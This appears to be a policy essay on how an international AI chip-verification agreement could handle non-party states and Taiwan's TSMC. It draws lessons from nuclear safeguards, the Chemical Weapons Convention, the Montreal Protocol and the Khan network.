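Five hidden chips may be less useful than five declared ones. Their owner needs power and spare parts, and must connect thousands of chips to train a large model, which makes the site easier to find. If the hidden chips are scattered among small offices, the figure of 14.5 remaining chips overstates what the state could do with them.

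## How older treaties fared when states stayed outside

The ledger above uses invented numbers, but real inspectorates have kept similar accounts for decades, and some states have always been missing from them. Three treaties rely on reports of what crosses borders, and each treats outsiders differently: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which most governments do not count as a party to any of the three. Taiwan does admit nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement.

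### Matching nuclear shipments with receipts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are declarations and inspections meant to show that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA, which carries out the inspections, reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024.

When Canada sends uranium to Japan, Canada reports the shipment to the IAEA and Japan reports the receipt, each normally within 30 days of the end of the month. The IAEA then pairs the two reports. In *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016) wrote that states reported about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between countries. Software could pair about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. If just a tenth of the 500,000 were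 foreign, staff had to work through about 37,500 by hand.

Many mismatches between shippers' and receivers' reports are clerical. The receiver may give a batch a new name or report its own measured weight, so Gilligan and colleagues want receivers to copy the shipper's figures first and correct them afterwards. At a workshop, officials practiced on cases such as a ship that breaks down and brings its cargo home after the state has reported the export. States with nuclear weapons report transfers voluntarily, and sometimes only the shipper reports one. Neither state has broken a rule, but the IAEA has no receiver's report to match with the shipper's. Some mismatches stay unresolved for years.

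There would be more chip transfers than nuclear transfers. The Institute for Progress estimates American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s. If each server holds eight chips and changes owner three times, there would be about 2.6 million server transfers a year, five times the nuclear figure, though many servers travel together on one invoice. Serial numbers would make matching the reports much easier than it is for uranium, as long as the buyer has to report the same serial numbers as the seller.

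The nuclear rules also cover exports of material to places where the IAEA applies no safeguards. The exporting state must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months. A chip agreement could put the same duty on a party that sells to a non-party, since the verifier would have no power over the buyer.

### What the suppliers knew about Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly found its declared nuclear material where it should have been. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for weapons at sites it had never declared.

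Iraq had bought some of the uranium from Brazil in the early 1980s, and neither country had reported the sale to the IAEA. Iraq's failure to report violated its safeguards agreement, but Brazil had not joined the treaty and had no general duty to report exports. The IAEA therefore had no Brazilian export report to check against Iraq's declarations. A party to an AI chip agreement could likewise hide chips it bought from a non-party by not reporting the purchase.

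Records of equipment sales could have revealed more. European companies, many of them German, had sold Iraq machine tools, special steel and centrifuge parts. Licensing offices had files on some of these sales, but nobody had to send them to the IAEA. Much of the equipment also had ordinary industrial uses, so an official who saw one file might have seen only a machine for shaping metal tubes. The manufacturers' own records did little to expose the program before the war, but afterward inspectors traced equipment they found in Iraq back to its makers and used those records to help reconstruct the program.

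In 1996, UN Security Council Resolution 1051 required states to notify UN inspectors of exports to Iraq of listed goods with both civilian and military uses, and required Iraq to report the imports. Council decisions of this kind bind every UN member, so an exporter couldn't avoid the duty by staying out of a treaty. But Iraq had lost a war, and no permanent member vetoed the resolution. China and the United States both have vetoes, and it's hard to imagine either letting the Council impose such a system on its own chip trade.

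### Equipment reports and the Khan network

The IAEA's remedy was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report its exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including the item, quantity, date and intended place of use. An importing state with a protocol must confirm the delivery if the IAEA asks. By 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force.

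This is a useful model for chips because the exporter must report a sale even if the buyer's government has accepted no obligations. But the list mainly covers equipment made specially for nuclear work, and would have missed many of the general-purpose machines that Iraq bought.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment program. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and avoided detection for years. Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but much of the network's equipment came from companies in states that had.

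The network ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia and shipped them to a trading company in Dubai. In October 2003 the authorities stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, and found Malaysian-made parts on their way to Libya. They found the parts because of British and American intelligence, not because anyone had compared Malaysia's exports with Dubai's imports.

The factory's owner said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police found no breach of Malaysian law. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol in force then and did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. Even if Malaysia had been required to report such exports, its government could have reported only what exporters told it. For the same reason, servers that leave Malaysia today described as "electric components" would be missing from even an honest government's reports.

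After the network was exposed, the IAEA set up a small unit to study covert nuclear trade. It encouraged governments and companies to volunteer information about suspicious enquiries, including orders that companies had refused. A chip verifier should ask for the same information. A refused order leaves no shipment records to match, but it can reveal a buyer who will probably try another seller.

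### Three rules for trading chemicals with outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and restricts trade with non-parties according to how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it.

| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-parties | Records of transfers |
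|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned | Both parties notify the inspectorate 30 days before a transfer, and declare it again the following year |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, except for weak mixtures and some retail goods | Annual totals for each chemical and partner country |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use | Annual totals, plus a certificate naming the end users |

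The rule for Schedule 3 would be the easiest to copy for chips. If Malaysia stayed outside an AI agreement, parties could still sell it servers, provided that a Malaysian ministry certified who would use them and promised that nobody would resell them. That would be better than a statement from the buyer, which could be a shell company with nothing to lose, because a ministry that signed a false certificate would put the whole country's supply at risk.

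The certificate doesn't let anyone check, though. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, reported that seven parties exported four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-parties in 2023 (OPCW, 2025). Its inspectors know that the chemicals left, but they have no right to visit the buyers.

### Seven mismatches in ten

Records of trade between parties have also been poor. For 2023, parties declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another. Of the 807 above the declaration threshold, 567 (70%) showed a discrepancy between the two countries' reports. These discrepancies involved 89 states, nearly half the membership.

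The mismatch rate has barely changed. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 mismatches out of 817 for 2019, or 71%. A mismatch here means that one country declared a trade above the threshold and the other declared nothing, or that their totals differed by more than the threshold. According to the World Trade Organization, the parties agreed on common meanings for "import" and "export" in 2008 to reduce the number of mismatches, but this evidently wasn't enough.

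Most of the discrepancies probably have the same mundane causes as mismatches in ordinary trade statistics, such as shipping delays and different ways of recording a cargo's origin. But when 70% of entries disagree, a mismatch is a poor warning that someone has diverted a shipment to a weapons program, because it would be one of several hundred.

Sender and receiver records match much more closely for Schedule 1 chemicals. Parties declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023. Both sender and receiver had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiver had reported the other. States take more care over these shipments because they are few and tightly controlled. Both governments also report each transfer before it happens, so they don't have to reconcile a year's totals afterwards. A chip ledger should follow this method, at least for large shipments.

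Joining the convention hasn't always given a government the power to obtain the records, either. By the end of 2024, 164 of the 193 parties had reported passing laws to carry out the convention, and the other 29 had not. Only 128 had laws covering all the basic requirements. A party without such a law may be unable to make a company declare anything. Of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations of past activity in 2024, a quarter were late.

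The OPCW inspected 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection that year. None of the visits left inspectors uncertain about compliance, but after 108 of them, inspectors recommended that the declaration include more information. Mistakes in declarations also led inspectors to visit three other facilities that were not open to inspection.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to put pressure on states that had not joined. It limits substances that destroy ozone, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Article 4 banned parties from importing CFCs from non-parties starting in January 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in January 1993. The parties later banned imports from non-parties of certain products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners.

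South Korea is the usual example of a state that joined because of the ban. It made CFCs and exported cars and appliances, so it stood to lose both supplies and customers. It joined in February 1992, ten months before the export ban took effect. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

States had other reasons to join besides the trade ban. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the early limits, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for that money. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes. The timing is consistent with the view that the trade ban helped, but it isn't enough to separate the ban's effect from the fund's.

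The ban was also easier to threaten because most large producers and buyers had already joined the treaty. An AI agreement that included the United States and its allies could threaten a similar ban against a country that wanted to build data centers, as the draft treaties propose. But owners of old refrigerators needed more CFCs whenever the gas leaked, while a data center can keep running the chips it already has.

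Trade bans did not stop smuggling among the parties. When rich countries stopped making most CFCs in 1996, smugglers brought in supplies from countries that could still make them, often labelling new gas as recycled. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, but licences could not reveal production at a factory that reported nothing. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although no country had reported making it. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China.

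### Nuclear inspectors in a place most states don't recognize

Taiwan's government, officially the Republic of China, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In 1971 the UN gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. When Beijing later joined the treaty, it called Taipei's ratification "illegal". IAEA inspectors have worked in Taiwan throughout.

The IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, signed in December 1971. Under the agreement, published as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), both governments must jointly notify the IAEA when nuclear material or equipment moves from the United States to Taiwan, normally within two weeks of its arrival. The notice gives the quantity, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the names of sender and receiver. Taiwan can send the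 items on to another country only if safeguards will apply there. These rules would work very well for AI chips if the notices also included serial numbers.

The United States stopped recognizing Taipei in 1979, but an American law passed that year kept the agreement in force. The two sides now deal through unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart. In December 2013 the offices signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement, which the White House sent to Congress the next month. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards, the new agreement lets the American side require Taiwan to keep and produce records, and the American side can also send inspectors whom Taiwan finds acceptable.

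Other suppliers had no safeguards agreement with Taiwan through which to sell it nuclear goods, so their exports were treated as if they came from the United States and added to the American inventory. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain have all used this arrangement. A chip agreement could treat SK Hynix's memory or ASML's machines in a similar way, so that South Korea and the Netherlands wouldn't need their own agreements with Taipei.

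Taiwan has also accepted later rules without signing a treaty. In March 1998 an IAEA official wrote to Taiwan's nuclear regulator to propose the measures of the Additional Protocol, and the regulator accepted by letter three months later. The Nuclear Safety Commission's web page *IAEA*, updated in December 2025, still lists routine and unannounced inspections among the regulator's work with the agency.

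In the 1970s and 1980s Taiwan carried out research that could have led to a nuclear weapon, despite the inspections under this arrangement. Washington pressed it to stop, and shut the program down in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA fled to the United States.

American pressure worked partly because Taiwan needed American fuel. According to the assessment sent to Congress in 2014, the United States made all the fuel for Taiwan's six power reactors. Taiwan also agreed to do without enrichment and reprocessing plants. The dependence is mutual with chips. Nvidia can't easily replace TSMC, so Washington would have less power to dictate how much TSMC must show a verifier.

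### Taiwan's chemical companies

Taiwan could not join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and nobody arranged a substitute like its nuclear arrangement. When the convention's ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties began in 2000, Taiwanese manufacturers risked losing their foreign suppliers, even if their products were peaceful.

In a leaked diplomatic cable, *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007), the American Institute in Taiwan reported that China had become Taiwan's only acknowledged source of imported Schedule 2 chemicals, and accused China of ignoring the convention's rules by supplying them. It added that Taiwan's production, use and trade of these chemicals remained entirely outside the convention's controls. This is the American view, and no public inspection confirms it. Beijing could answer that Taiwan is part of China, so the shipments were domestic trade.

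If the cable is right, the ban gave inspectors no records from Taiwan and made Taiwanese companies more dependent on China. The ban was also meant to encourage outsiders to join the treaty, but it couldn't do that with Taiwan, which wasn't allowed to join.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017) judged Taiwan's export controls strong and modern but concluded that its isolation still made it a target for illicit trade. The center identified 25 export-control cases involving Taiwanese people or companies. These cases don't prove that isolation was the cause, since a major port and exporter like Taiwan would have some anyway.

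Taiwan does report to some international bodies, including the WTO. It belongs to the WTO under a name that avoids the question of sovereignty, as the organization admits separate customs territories as well as states. The WTO's *Chinese Taipei #2819 (v.1)* (2016) records Taiwan's ban on importing and exporting certain toxic chemicals. However, the international body responsible for chemical weapons receives no declarations from Taiwan.

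### What Beijing might accept

Each precedent suggests a way to handle TSMC's records. The objections in the table are inferences from China's past positions, since nobody has publicly put these proposals to China.

| Precedent | How it would work for TSMC | Beijing's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | A three-way agreement lets the verifier inspect TSMC, with joint American and Taiwanese reports of shipments | It treats Taipei as a separate signatory and gives Washington a special role |
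| Chemical Weapons Convention | Taiwan stays out, and parties may not trade chips with it | Little on status, though China would lose a supplier too |
| Montreal Protocol | Taiwan follows the rules and submits data without joining | The parties would have to find that Taiwan, as a "State", complies |
| WTO | Taiwan joins as a separate customs territory | The name, and the order in which the two sides join |

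The chemical model would make no sense for advanced chips, because the parties would be banning most of their own supply. The ozone treaty is a better model. Its Article 4 lets parties trade normally with a non-party if the parties agree that the non-party is complying and it has submitted its data. Taiwan adopted the protocol's controls voluntarily and ended its use of new CFCs in 1996, on the timetable for developed countries. However, Article 4 uses the word "State", so negotiators of a chip agreement could instead write "any territory with its own customs service".

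For decades China has tolerated the nuclear arrangement for Taiwan, but it never had to approve it. The three-way agreement dates from 1971, and the People's Republic joined the IAEA only in 1984. If China were a founding party to an AI agreement, it could refuse an arrangement for Taiwan from the start. The MIRI draft would also give China a veto over the verifier.

Careful wording may remove some of the difficulty of including Taiwan. The IAEA adds Taiwan to a list of states in a footnote that reads "And Taiwan, China" and says that its labels imply no opinion about legal status. Taiwan dislikes such labels but has continued to admit the inspectors. China also accepted Taiwan's entry into the WTO. China joined first, in December 2001, and Taiwan followed three weeks later.

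Beijing might instead offer to submit Taiwan's chip records itself. Taipei would almost certainly refuse, and China cannot compel TSMC to produce them. Taiwan's trade administration can, so the verifier needs Taipei's cooperation more than its signature on the agreement. An exchange of letters like the one in 1998 might be the least provocative way to secure that cooperation. China would still want assurance that American officials had not edited the records, which is a reason for TSMC to send them directly to the verifier.

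### Where chips differ

Inspectors can check nuclear declarations physically, because plutonium and uranium give off radiation and a cloth wiped across a bench can pick up particles that show what somebody handled there. The OPCW, which inspects chemical sites, took samples for analysis during six of its industry inspections in 2024. CFCs end up in the air, where they can be measured. An H100 chip leaves no such trace, so a verifier with a false record has fewer ways to discover the truth without finding the chip.

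Nuclear material is concentrated at a limited number of licensed sites, and ordinary companies have no reason to keep any, whereas companies make AI chips in the millions and resell, lease and repair them. These companies also have more to lose from disclosure than a state-owned power plant does, because a customer list can be worth a lot to a competitor.

Chips age quickly compared with nuclear material. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 will remain after 24,000 years, so inspectors must still account for material produced decades ago. An H100 from 2023 will probably matter little by the early 2030s, because newer chips will do the same work with much less power. If a transit state joins late, the gap in its earlier records will therefore matter less over time. But a verifier can't leave mismatches unresolved for years, as the IAEA sometimes has, because the owner may have finished using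 the chips by then.

### Which remedies worked

Trade bans worked best against states that needed what the parties sold and were free to join. Both conditions held for the Montreal Protocol, which also provided money for poorer members. Bans have not brought the last holdouts into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Egypt and Israel have security reasons for staying outside. Parties to an AI agreement could reasonably expect a sales ban to bring in Malaysia or Indonesia, especially if the agreement also guaranteed supplies to members, but not a state that saw secret computing power as essential to its defense.

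The best records from outside a treaty come from the side agreement with Taiwan, which has produced joint notices, inventories and inspections for more than half a century. It needed a willing government in Taiwan and the United States as a powerful partner. Without such an agreement for chemicals, the inspectorate got no declarations from Taiwan.

Suppliers' reports about non-parties have the weakest record of giving warning. Nobody collected the relevant reports on Iraq before 1991, and intelligence, not a supplier's report, exposed the Khan shipment. Such reports could work better for chips, because an official who sees an order for 10,000 H100s doesn't have to guess their purpose, as he would with a machine that shapes metal tubes. A supplier's report also needs no help from the non-party, so it is the only one of the three remedies a verifier could still use if both Malaysia and its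 data centers refused to cooperate. It would identify the chips that Malaysia received, but not the ones that had since left.
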